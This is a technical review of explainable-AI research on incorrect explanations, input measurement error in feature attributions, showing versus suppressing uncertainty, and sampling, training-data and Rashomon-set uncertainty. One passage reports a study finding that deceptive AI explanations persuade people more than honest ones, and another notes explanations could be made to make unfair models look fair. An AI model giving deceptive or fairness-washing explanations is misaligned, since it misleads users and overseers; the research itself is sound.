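*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when correct advice comes with an incorrect explanation. In the study, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever support their group received, then six more alone. GPT-4o supplied the advice and explanations, and the researchers made sure the advice was always correct. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words.

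| Support for the twelve buildings | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Because the advice was always right, accuracy with support is how often people chose the recommended answer. Incorrect explanations reduced it by 6.5 points compared with correct ones (p = 0.021), but by only about 2 points compared with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

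The lost points may not reflect bad reasoning. An explanation that contradicts the advice is normally a reason to doubt the advice. Doubt was always a mistake in this experiment only because the researchers had removed all the wrong advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether bad explanations would have prevented any over-reliance.

Spitzer and colleagues' data give little support to their further conclusion that incorrect explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone afterwards. The gap between 63.3% and 72.5% was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), people given only advice did about as well, and the group given incorrect explanations had still improved by 11 points since the start. The evidence that this group learned wrong reasons is stronger. They described the styles less well than people given only advice (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons),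 though not clearly worse than people given correct explanations.

A second experiment did include wrong advice. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, asked 136 people, 83 of them expert birders, to identify birds before and after seeing a model's answer. Some participants saw the three images that the model treated as most similar. The researchers called this explanation correct if all three showed the species the model had named, and incorrect if at least two showed something else. Correct examples made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Experts who had identified a bird correctly and then received wrong advice kept their own answer 57% of the time when the examples were incorrect and 29% of the time when the examples were correct. The researchers did not find this pattern with written explanations.

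Calling the mismatched examples "incorrect" is slightly unfair. If a model treats a warbler as most similar to three birds of other species, showing those birds may be faithful to the model, and it gives the expert a reason to doubt the answer. Changing the explanation to match the advice would remove that warning.

Most errors in real explanations are partial, and people can't check them against the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled the size of the error. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes based on a peak or a valley in one short stretch. As an explanation, shading covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. After 20 practice rounds, people predicted the AI's answers from the lines and the shading. They were right 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% of the time, respectively, while guessing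 would give 50%. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% coverage was inconclusive, but at 70% coverage the explanation was nearly useless, and nobody shown 70% or 55% coverage scored above 75%.

People's sense that they understood the AI declined much less. At 70% and 55%, about four in ten still agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct shading. Many people had to guess even with fully correct shading, because it showed them where to look but not what to look for.

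Plausible explanations don't always make people follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none. But *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports, from an experiment with about 1,200 people, that deceptive explanations of trivia and news headlines were more convincing than honest ones. The results may differ because most people have their own opinion of a song but can't check an unfamiliar fact. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that in chest X-ray reading, where checking takes training, the factual correctness of an explanation affected how useful it was.

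### How much to leave out

A full explanation takes time to read and can draw attention away from other information. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people whose sheets showed the real decision trees looked at the overview of the system about half as often as people who saw the one-feature rule. They also expressed about twice as much uncertainty about how the recommender worked as the other participants.

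People also normally explain things to each other selectively. Sokol and Flach give the example of a light switch: someone who only wants light needs to know that flipping the switch turns on the bulb, but not how the electrons move. They also note that people prefer *contrastive* explanations, which answer the question "why this and not that?" For the inspector, the question is why the score is above 55 rather than at or below it. The score would have been 49 with a at zero, 58 with b at zero, and 65 with c at zero. Only a makes the difference between acting and not acting, so "+12 from a" is a good short answer.

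This answer also most needs a statement of error, since a one-unit mistake in a is enough to reverse the decision. An inspector who sees a single number with no stated error may assume that somebody would have mentioned a doubtful reading. None of these experiments tested whether people take a missing statement of error as a sign of certainty. The risk seems real, though, because Kulesza and colleagues' participants filled gaps with wrong guesses, and many of Baer and colleagues' participants felt they understood a system whose answers they could barely predict.

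Spitzer and colleagues suggest layered explanations, in which people open further detail when they want it. This suits the contributions of b and c but not the error in a, because an inspector who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to open the next layer. A short display could instead show: "+12 from a, −1 from the other readings together; a may be wrong by 1, which would bring the score down to 55." This is still quick to read and, provided b and c are accurate, omits only details that couldn't change today's decision.

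## Measurement error in the inputs and what it does to an explanation

If reading a is really 1 instead of 2, its true contribution to the inspector's score is +6 instead of +12. The list of contributions is then wrong about today's risk, even though it describes the formula perfectly. To find out how wrong the list might be, we have to calculate how much the likely error in each reading could change its contribution.

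Suppose that the *standard error* of a reading, meaning the standard deviation of its error, is 1.0 for a and 0.5 for c, and that b is exact. Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and independent, so knowing the error in a doesn't help predict the error in c.

### From the readings to the contributions

The most direct method is *Monte Carlo sampling*, or repeated random simulation. A computer draws a plausible true value for each reading, with the recorded value as the centre and the standard error as the spread. It calculates the contributions and the score for those values, and then does the same again many times. Three draws might look like this:

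| a | b | c | From a | From b | From c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 0.7 | +16.8 | +3 | −2.8 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | +5.4 | +3 | −4.8 | 53.6 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 | +9.6 | +3 | −1.6 | 61.0 |

In the last draw the two errors cancel, so the score is still 61, but for different reasons. After many draws, the standard deviation of each column measures how uncertain that number is. The share of scores above 55 estimates the probability that the true score is above the threshold. With 1,000 draws, that estimate is typically off by about 0.01.

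The other method is a formula. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, write it as

Var(e) ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

where e is the explanation, here the list of three contributions. Σ is a table describing the errors in the inputs. Its diagonal holds the square of each standard error, and the other cells record how far the errors in two inputs tend to go together. J, the *Jacobian*, is a table of slopes: the cell in row i and column j is the change in contribution i for each unit of change in input j. Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The slopes in J belong to the explanation and not to the model, a difference that becomes important with real explanation methods.

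The formula is a first-order approximation because it treats the explanation as linear near the recorded inputs. A small input error Δx changes the explanation by about J Δx. Multiplying a single uncertain input by 6 multiplies its standard deviation by 6 and its variance by 36. J Σ Jᵀ extends this variance calculation to several inputs at once.

The inspector's model is a straight line already, so the formula is exact. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* also settles what the contributions must be: this 2025 paper shows that on a linear model, any attribution method with additive completeness, linearity and one further condition gives exactly the slope times the input. Measured from zero, the contributions are therefore 6a, 3b and −4c, and the tables have zeros everywhere except on the diagonal:

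J = diag(6, 3, −4)

Σ = diag(1, 0, 0.25)

J Σ Jᵀ = diag(36, 0, 4)

The standard deviations of the contributions are the square roots of 36, 0 and 4, which are 6, 0 and 2. The inspector's list becomes +12 ± 6 from a, +3 from b and −4 ± 2 from c.

The variance of the score is 36 + 4 = 40, so the score is 61 ± 6.3. The combined error is less than the sum of the two errors, 8, because independent errors partly cancel. The score is 6 points, or 0.95 standard deviations, above the threshold of 55, so the probability that the true score exceeds the threshold is about 0.83. The payoffs in the earlier example required a probability of at least 0.9 to act, so the inspector shouldn't act on a score of 61. Nine tenths of the variance comes from a, so that is the obvious reading to repeat.

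This calculation assumes that the inspector knows nothing about a beyond today's reading. Suppose past records show that a averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1 from day to day. A reading of 2 is then more likely to be too high than too low. Since the records and the instrument are equally precise, the best estimate of a is halfway between 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The contribution from a falls to +9 ± 4.2, the score falls to 58 ± 4.7, and the probability that the true score exceeds 55 falls to about 0.74. The case for acting is therefore weaker, even though the uncertainty is smaller. Software that only adds noise around the recorded value would not make this correction.

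### When errors don't stay in their own row

If the same instrument takes readings a and c, it may read high on both. The uncertainty of each contribution is still ± 6 and ± 2, but the uncertainty of the score changes, because an error that raises a's contribution now lowers c's. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the variance of the score is

40 − 24ρ

With perfectly matched errors (ρ = 1), the score is 61 ± 4 and the probability of exceeding 55 is about 0.93. With perfectly opposed errors (ρ = −1), the score is 61 ± 8 and the probability is about 0.77. An inspector who needs a probability of at least 90% should act in the first case but not the second, yet the explanation lists the same contributions with the same errors in both. A display that shows an error for each contribution therefore also needs to show the error in the total, because the reader can't work it out from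 the individual errors.

When features interact, an error in one can also make another's contribution uncertain. The previous section used the formula 50 + 12a²b, with a and b both equal to 1, where SHAP gives 6 points to each reading and integrated gradients gives 8 to a and 4 to b. Suppose a has a standard error of 0.1 and b is exact. By the first-order formula, SHAP's contribution from each reading becomes +6 ± 1.2. The inspector knows b exactly but still can't be sure of its contribution, because that contribution depends on a. With integrated gradients, the errors are ± 1.6 for a and ± 0.8 for b. Under both methods, the two errors rise and fall together, so they add directly and the score is 62 ± 2.4.

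So "± 1.2 from b" doesn't mean that the instrument measuring b is faulty. Someone who read it that way might send the wrong instrument for repair.

The first-order formula also becomes less accurate as errors grow. If the standard error of *a* in this example were 0.5, the formula would put the score at 62 ± 12. The exact figures are a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 12.7, because *a* is squared, so overestimating it raises the score more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers the score. Monte Carlo sampling captures this shift in the average, which the formula misses.

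### Do real explanation methods register the error?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the two calculations on small neural networks. One network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The other predicted the fuel economy of cars from nine features, such as horsepower. The researchers tested five methods of attribution:

- *Saliency* gives the slope of the output with respect to each input.
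- *Gradient × input* multiplies that slope by the input's value.
- *Guided backpropagation* is a version of the slope that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.
- Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline.
- *Occlusion* covers part of the input and records how much the output changes.

They added normally distributed noise to every pixel or feature, at ten levels with standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5, and measured how much the explanations varied. In separate runs, they added noise to the weights in the network's last layer to roughly imitate the differences between models trained on the same data. The noise in the inputs corresponds to input uncertainty, and the noise in the weights corresponds to epistemic uncertainty.

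To compare methods, they reduced each table of variances to one number, the *mean uncertainty in the explanation*:

MUE = Tr(Σₑ) / (m ‖e‖²)

Tr(Σₑ) is the sum of the variances of the attributions, m is the number of attributions, and ‖e‖² is the sum of the squared attributions. For the inspector's list, Tr(Σₑ) / (m‖e‖²) is 40 / (3 × 169), or about 0.08. This ratio is useful for comparing methods that work on different scales, but it would be a poor summary for an inspector because it doesn't show that nearly all the uncertainty is in a.

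Averaged over ten cases from each dataset, the results fell into three patterns:

| Method | Noise in car features | Noise in digit images | Noise in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | No variation at low noise | Plateau | Formula works |
| Guided backpropagation | No variation at low noise | Plateau | Formula works |
| Gradient × input | Formula works | Plateau | Formula works |
| Integrated gradients | Formula works | Plateau | Formula works |
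| Occlusion | Formula works | Formula works | Formula works |

Where the formula works, the explanation's variance grows in proportion to the variance of the noise, and the formula and the simulation agree.

The lack of variation in some methods has a simple mathematical cause here, so it isn't evidence that they are more dependable. The fuel-economy network uses *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The network's output is therefore made up of flat pieces joined at creases, and the slope is constant within each piece. Small noise leaves the car on the same piece, so a method that reports only the slope gives the same answer each time.

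The inspector's formula has the same slopes everywhere, so a saliency explanation of today's score would be 6, 3 and −4 whatever the readings were, and J would contain only zeros. The calculated uncertainty of the explanation would therefore be zero, even though the score itself is uncertain by 6.3 points. This is strictly correct, because the slopes are certain, but an inspector who saw "6 ± 0" beside reading a could easily think that the reading was reliable.

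Models made of steps can mislead in the same way. Suppose a decision tree adds 12 points only if a is above 1.9. At a = 2, a tiny change in a doesn't affect the output, so the first-order formula gives an uncertainty of zero. But if a has a standard error of 1.0, there is a 46% chance that its true value is at or below 1.9 and that the 12 points should not be there. Monte Carlo sampling would reveal this immediately.

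A simple check is to run both the model and the explanation on each simulated set of inputs. If neither the score nor the explanation changes, the case is probably stable. If the score changes but the explanation doesn't, the explanation is insensitive to this kind of error, and its stability isn't evidence that the inputs are good enough. Another check is to change something that should affect the explanation. Chiaburu and colleagues cite earlier research in which some widely used saliency methods produced similar explanations for a trained network and one with random weights. Those explanations were very stable but contained little information about what the network had learned.

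The plateau is the opposite problem. For the digit images, the explanations from all four gradient-based methods varied just as much when the noise was minute as when it was much larger. Chiaburu and colleagues trace this to the ReLU units, since the plateau disappeared when they removed them. A single unit shows how a crease can have this effect. If its input is exactly zero, any noise at all pushes it to one side or the other, where the slope is either 0 or 1. The slope then has a variance of 0.25 whether the noise is a tenth or a millionth. (Methods that estimate attributions from random samples can also plateau, because their own sampling adds noise.)

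A ± calculated for such an explanation would be large, but it would reflect the shape of the network more than any doubt about the image. Other researchers have found that changes to an image too small to see can drastically alter a gradient-based explanation without changing the prediction. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) starts from that finding and proposes damping the noise by weighting the points along the path from baseline to input almost equally, unless the model's sensitivity at some point justifies more weight. The difficulty for any such method is keeping the real sensitivity. Damping would harm the inspector's list if it removed the ± 6 on a, because the score really depends that strongly on a doubtful reading.

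Chiaburu and colleagues suggest comparing the formula with the simulation before deciding whether to report uncertainty in an explanation. If the two agree, the ± is probably meaningful, and if they diverge, the method may be unreliable for errors of that size. The comparison seems sensible as a warning sign, but agreement alone isn't enough, since both gave zero for saliency on the car data.

Their results come from two simple networks, ten cases per dataset and noise of equal size on every input. Real errors are often skewed, or larger for some cases than for others, and the researchers leave such errors for future work. Schiller, Chiaburu and Zullich (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, have since proposed a similar test for uncertainty attributions, which checks whether the attributions reflect a deliberate increase in epistemic uncertainty.

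### Showing the error or suppressing it

A designer who knows that some contributions are doubtful can show that uncertainty to users or suppress those contributions. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied both options in *Show or Suppress?*, using simulations, interviews and an experiment that is still the main user study of input uncertainty in explanations.

*Showing* means displaying each attribution's uncertainty beside it. Wang and colleagues calculated this uncertainty by Monte Carlo sampling and displayed a ± range that covered 90% of the simulated values. For a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so in their format the inspector would see +12 ± 9.9 from a and −4 ± 3.3 from c, which describe the same errors as standard deviations of ± 6 and ± 2. A reader who doesn't know which convention a display uses could misjudge the error by more than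 half.

*Suppressing* means giving less attribution to uncertain inputs and shifting it to others. Wang and colleagues did this by *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the quantity that a fitting procedure tries to make as small as possible. In outline, the procedure minimises

usual error + λ × (penalty for attribution to uncertain inputs)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, uncertain inputs get their normal share of the explanation. As λ rises, the explanation relies less on those inputs, but its fit gets worse.

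The inspector's list can illustrate the effect with an invented penalty. Keep the total at +11, and look for new contributions φ that minimise

Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ⁰)² + λ Σ σᵢ² φᵢ²

where φᵢ⁰ is the original contribution of reading i and σᵢ is the reading's standard error. The first sum keeps the new list close to the old one, and the second penalises large contributions from doubtful readings. With λ = 1, the list changes from +12, +3 and −4 to about +7.1, +5.3 and −1.4.

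The new list still adds up to 61 and attributes less of the score to a, but it is no longer faithful to the formula. It shows b adding 5.3 points, when b adds 3. An inspector who trusted the list would expect the score to be 55.7 with b at zero, but it would be 58. The score is also as uncertain as before, because only its description has changed. The list now makes a look less important than it is, although a is the one reading whose error could reverse the decision.

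Suppression is easier to defend when it changes the model too. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature with standard errors of 1.0 and 0.5 degrees. A model that averages them equally has an error of about 0.56 degrees. A model that puts 80% of the weight on the better thermometer has an error of about 0.45 degrees, and an explanation that gives the worse one a small share accurately describes this better model. This works because both thermometers measure the same temperature, so one can substitute for the other. The inspector has no substitute for a, so a model that gave it less weight would respond less to errors in a but also less to real changes in it.

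### The wine-inspection experiment

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people inspected wines with help from a system that explained its output. The analysis covered 131 participants, with 15 trials per condition. The baseline condition showed ordinary attributions that did not account for uncertainty.

Showing uncertainty made people take about a fifth longer (18.3 seconds rather than 15.3), and they made no more correct decisions than with the baseline. Only suppressing uncertainty significantly increased correct decisions over the baseline, by about 1.3 out of 15, or nearly 9 percentage points. It also raised people's trust in the system.

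These results favour suppression, but they come from trials in which the system was always right. Anything that made people more willing to accept its output would have produced more correct decisions, whether or not it helped them judge the output. The experiment therefore can't show whether the added trust was warranted, and Wang and colleagues expect suppression to lead to misplaced trust when a prediction is wrong.

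A rough calculation indicates how much this could matter. Suppose that suppression makes people accept the output 9 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, and that rejecting a wrong output always leads to a correct decision. If the system is right with probability p, accuracy changes by

9p − 9(1 − p) = 9(2p − 1)

percentage points. The gain is 9 points for a system that is always right, about 5 points for one that is right 80% of the time, and nothing for one that is right half the time. It could be worse than this in practice, because the errors would not be spread evenly. A system that depends on doubtful readings is most likely to be wrong when those readings are badly off, and those are the cases in which suppression plays down the doubtful readings.

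The design also put showing measurement error at a disadvantage, because a report of the error is valuable only if it sometimes changes the best choice. If the system is always right, the best choice is always to follow it, and an honest statement of doubt can only slow people down or put them off. The extra three seconds are good evidence that showing the error slows people down, but the lack of a gain is very weak evidence about its benefits, because the experiment left almost no room for any.

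Even so, it is informative that showing the margin of error didn't increase correct decisions. People sometimes hope that being open about a good system's limits in this way will make users more comfortable with it. If that had happened here, correct decisions should have increased.

### Later evidence

There appears to be no published replication of this experiment, and no version in which the system is sometimes wrong. In *Concerning Uncertainty*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, published up to April 2025, on explanations that include uncertainty. They found that most of the papers evaluated the explanations mainly by the model's performance or the output's stability, and overlooked how people perceive and use them. When people did take part, they were often experts who judged whether an explanation fitted what they knew. The review doesn't include even Wang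 and colleagues' original study, so it isn't evidence of whether a replication exists, but it suggests that few researchers have been looking at the question.

The closest later experiment deals with *systematic* error, which always goes in the same direction. The calculations so far assume random errors, which are as likely to be high as low. If the inspector's instrument always overstates a by 0.5, every list overstates a's contribution by 3 points. Repeating the measurement doesn't correct this, and neither does Monte Carlo sampling, because it centres its draws on the wrong value. In the version of the first-order formula for systematic error, a fixed error δ shifts the explanation by about J δ, but using it requires knowing δ.

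*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) is by Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, two of whom also worked on the wine study. It examines photographs that were blurred, had shifted colours or were taken in poor light. The explanations were heatmaps of the areas that mattered most to a network's classification. Blur shifted the heatmaps. In one image labelled "fish", the highlighted area moved from the fish to the man holding it. More training on blurred images improved the network's classifications but did not fix its heatmaps. The researchers therefore trained a new network both to classify the blurred image and to reproduce the heatmap that an ordinary network gives for the sharp version.

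They then asked 155 people to identify what was in a photograph, given the image, the network's label and one of the heatmaps. With no blur, people were right 99% of the time whichever heatmap they saw. With strong blur they were right about 80% of the time, and the heatmap again made little difference. It mattered only at the blur level in between, where people made errors in 18.2% of trials with the distorted heatmap and 9.5% with the corrected one. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 9 points.

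This result fits the idea that an explanation is most useful when people can almost do the task. It also shows that an input error can damage an explanation enough to affect people's answers, which the wine study did not test directly. It is less helpful for choosing between showing and suppressing a distorted explanation, because the corrected heatmap replaced the distorted one with an estimate of what it would have been without the error. Correction is the best option when it is available, but it requires sharp images to learn from. The inspector would similarly need days on which somebody had measured *a* both badly and well.

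Correcting an explanation, like suppressing it, can hide a sign that the output may be wrong. The distorted heatmap accurately showed what the ordinary network was using in the blurred image, so a person who saw the man highlighted had a reason to be suspicious of the label. Zhang and colleagues trained their new network to classify better as well as to explain better, which makes the corrected heatmap easier to justify. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to make an unfair model's explanations look fair.

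A better test of showing against suppressing would include cases where measurement error put the output on the wrong side of the threshold. With the inspector's instruments, this would happen on about one in six days that look like today. The test would also vary the size of the error from case to case, so that a stated margin gave people information they couldn't get from the reading alone. Showing could then justify its extra three seconds by leading people to reject some of the wrong outputs. Any trust added by suppressing would count against it whenever the output was wrong.

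## How certain the explanation itself is

If the inspector's readings were exact, the contributions of +12, +3 and −4 would be exact too, because they come straight from the formula. Most models are too complicated for that, and their explanations can be uncertain even when every input is correct. This has three main causes besides the disagreements between explanation methods described earlier. The software may estimate the contributions from a random sample, the model may have learned from too little data, or another model may be equally accurate but give different reasons for the same output.

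Researchers can measure each kind of doubt, but a reassuring result means something different in each case:

| Source of doubt | A reassuring result | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A narrow interval | More sampling would barely change the explanation | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Limited training data | A narrow interval | The explanation is probably close to that of the best possible model | Whether the assumptions behind the interval hold |
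| Equally accurate models | Full agreement | All the models compared support the same statement | Whether other good models would, and whether it is true of the world |

None of these results allows for errors in the inputs, which add further doubt.

### Random sampling

Calculating SHAP values exactly usually requires the model's output for every combination of features. Three readings have 8 combinations, but 30 have over a billion. Two popular methods therefore use random samples: *KernelSHAP*, which estimates SHAP values, and *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Both create random variations of the case, called *perturbations*, run the model on each one, and fit a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients φ are the explanation, and the software chooses them to minimise

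Σ π(z) [f(z) − φᵀz]²

where f(z) is the model's output for perturbation z, φᵀz is the linear formula's output, and π(z) is a weight. LIME gives more weight to perturbations near the case, while KernelSHAP uses weights that make the coefficients estimates of SHAP values. A new sample gives new coefficients, so two runs on the same case can disagree.

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, reran additive feature attribution methods many times on fixed models. They found almost no correlation between a feature's attribution and how much it varied between runs (0.13 on diabetes records and 0.01 on artificial data), so a large attribution isn't necessarily dependable. LIME's ranking of features hardly changed for about 69% of the diabetes cases, but for only about 28% of the artificial ones. Whang and Stoyanovich (2026), in *Explanation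 Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that reruns of SHAP gave different explanations even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed Bayesian versions of both methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They assume that

f(z) = φᵀz + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

so the model's output equals the linear formula's plus a normally distributed error, which tends to be smaller for perturbations with more weight. The software starts with vague assumptions about φ and σ² and updates them using the perturbations. The result is a probability distribution for each coefficient. Its mean is the usual LIME or KernelSHAP value, and its middle 95% is a *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the coefficient if the assumptions hold. For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, the intervals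 from 100 perturbations overlapped too much to show which feature mattered most. With 2,000 perturbations, the defendant's sex clearly did.

The same calculation estimates how many more perturbations are needed for a given precision. For a 95% interval that extends a distance W on each side, the number is

G = 4s² / (π̄ (W/1.96)²) − S

where S is the number of perturbations in a pilot run, s² is the pilot fit's average squared error, and π̄ is the average weight. If S = 200, s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, then an interval of ± 0.05 needs about 415 more perturbations, and an interval of ± 0.025 needs about 2,260 more. Halving the interval quadruples the total. In tests on images of the digit 4, some images needed only about 200 perturbations while others needed up to 20,000, so no single default setting would suit them all.

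Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by checking whether those computed from 100 perturbations contained the values that the same method gave with 10,000. BayesLIME's 95% intervals did so 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's did so 88% to 98% of the time. The intervals therefore predict fairly well what more sampling would show. But the intervals and the values they were checked against came from the same kind of linear fit, so the test doesn't show whether a linear fit describes the model well.

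An attribution can have a narrow interval and still be badly misleading. Suppose a model adds 10(a − 2)² points to a score, and today a = 2. If the perturbations are spread evenly on both sides of 2, the best straight line is flat, so the coefficient for a is zero. More sampling shrinks the interval around zero, and an inspector could confidently conclude that a doesn't matter. Yet the score would be 10 points higher if a were 1 or 3. The error term ε would reveal the problem, because with more sampling its spread settles at the size of the misfit instead of shrinking to zero. A display that includes the credible interval should therefore also report how well the linear formula fits.

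### Limited training data

Even an exact explanation describes only the model that somebody happened to train. That is enough for checking the model, but someone who wants to learn about the world needs to know how the explanation would look for the *true model*, which describes exactly how outcomes depend on the inputs. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, estimate how far off an explanation might be by simulating worlds in which the true model is known. Their *conformal explanation intervals* work as follows:

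1. Train a model on the real data and explain it. Suppose the contribution from a is +12.
2. Draw an imaginary true model at random from a *prior*, a distribution over the models that seemed plausible before anyone saw the data.
3. Keep the real inputs, but replace the real outcomes with outcomes generated by the imaginary model.
4. Train a new model on this artificial data, and record how far its explanation is from the imaginary model's.
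5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 times, and use the 96th smallest distance as the margin of error.

If that distance is 5 points, the interval for a is +12 ± 5. The 96th smallest distance gives a 95% interval because, if the real world resembles a draw from the prior, the real error is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 errors (100 simulated and one real). It therefore has a 96/101 chance, just over 95%, of being no larger than the 96th smallest simulated error.

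Marx and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave each network the same picture of a 2 and used a version of SHAP to calculate every pixel's attribution for the answer "2". With 10 training images, the range of plausible attributions was wide for many pixels. It narrowed with 100 images and again with 1,000, and was negligible by 10,000. Nobody knows the true attributions for these pixels, so the example can't show whether the ranges contained them. The guarantee also depends on the choice of prior for the network's weights, and it is hard to say what a reasonable prior would be.

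The researchers could check the intervals on simulated data, where they knew the true model. Each dataset had 100 examples and three features, two of which were almost identical.

| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the model 100 times | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian calculation with the correct prior | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal intervals with the correct prior | 96% | 1.05 |
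| Worst-case limits, no prior | 100% | 3.93 |

The poor result for refitting is important because retraining a model several times is an obvious way to test an explanation. Refitted models can all make the same mistake. For instance, when two features are nearly identical and only one matters, each refit may split the credit between them, producing very similar explanations that are all wrong.

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the worlds in the prior, so it doesn't guarantee a 95% chance that the interval contains the truth for any particular dataset. When the prior was centred on the wrong values, the conformal intervals still contained the truth 99% of the time, compared with 75% for the Bayesian ones, but a different mistake in the prior could have a different effect. Even if an interval contains the truth, changing a feature may not change the outcome, because the true model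 may reflect correlation without causation.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) avoids using a prior by calculating how much SHAP values could change if the training data included a few more cases with unknown outcomes. If a decision tree puts a patient in a group of 10 past patients, 8 of whom fell ill, it gives a risk of 0.8. Two more patients in the group could move that risk as low as 8/12 (0.67) or as high as 10/12 (0.83). If the group had 100 patients, 80 of whom fell ill, two more could move the risk only to between 0.78 and 0.80. The resulting range for each SHAP value is easy to interpret, but the method doesn't state how likely the range is to contain the true value.

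### Equally accurate models

The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error is below a chosen limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one arbitrary member of this set.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often the explanations of such models differ. The study trained four models based on decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP rankings of the features in cases where all five gave the same classification. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. For COMPAS defendants whom one tree-based model and the linear model both rated high-risk, the tree-based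 model relied most on prior convictions and the linear model on age.

However, two models can give the same classification without giving the same output, just as scores of 61 and 75 both mean the inspector should act. Exact SHAP values depend only on the reference data and how a model's output varies with its inputs, so if two models have the same reference data but different SHAP values, their outputs must differ for some inputs. The linear model was also slightly less accurate than the others (79% versus about 82%), and the study used a different version of SHAP to explain it. The figure of 35.4% may therefore overstate disagreement among interchangeable models. Still, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights can have very different attributions.

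One response is to keep only the statements on which all good models agree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five neural networks trained on artificial data. In the true formula, x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, x₃ has a smaller effect in the case being explained, and x₄ has none. The networks were similarly accurate and gave outputs between 9.05 and 10.05 for this case.

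| Feature | Average SHAP value | Variance across networks | What all five networks agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.90 | 0.34 | Raises the output by more than x₃ |
| x₂ | 4.65 | 0.46 | Raises the output by more than x₃ |
| x₃ | 2.23 | 0.10 | Raises the output |
| x₄ | −0.15 | 0.12 | Nothing, not even the direction |

The averages suggest that x₂ matters more than x₁, which is false. Four of the networks ranked them that way, but the second most accurate network reversed the order, so the consensus explanation leaves the two unranked. The variances are less helpful because they are highest for x₁ and x₂, which could make a reader doubt that these features matter, even though all five networks ranked them as the top two.

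With only five networks, a sixth might break the consensus. For some simpler kinds of model, Laberge and colleagues can check every model within the error limit. They did this for house prices, allowing about $200 more error than the best-fitting model. For the cheapest house, priced at $52,000, poor materials and a very small first floor lowered the predicted price in all the good models. The lack of a garage also lowered it in the best-fitting model but not in some equally acceptable ones, so the consensus explanation omits it. A stricter error limit would hide some of these differences, while loosening the limit far enough would leave no consensus to report.

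### Withholding or choosing an explanation

Instead of attaching an interval to every explanation, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose using the uncertainty of the prediction to decide what to show:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks relevant training data.
- If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual, in this case the most similar training example with a different label.
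- If both are low, show a feature attribution.

The last two rules are based on the idea that when aleatoric uncertainty is high, cases with different labels usually lie close together. A small change to a case can then alter the prediction, so a counterfactual will be close to the case, while attributions are likely to be unstable.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten small tabular datasets with several measures of uncertainty. When they measured aleatoric uncertainty from the labels of the seven nearest training cases, higher uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals in all ten datasets (correlations of −0.45 to −0.89). When they measured it with a collection of decision trees, the relationship was often weak, and reversed in two datasets. By the first measure, higher aleatoric uncertainty also went with less stable SHAP values in seven datasets, and in nine after the researchers removed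 the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty.

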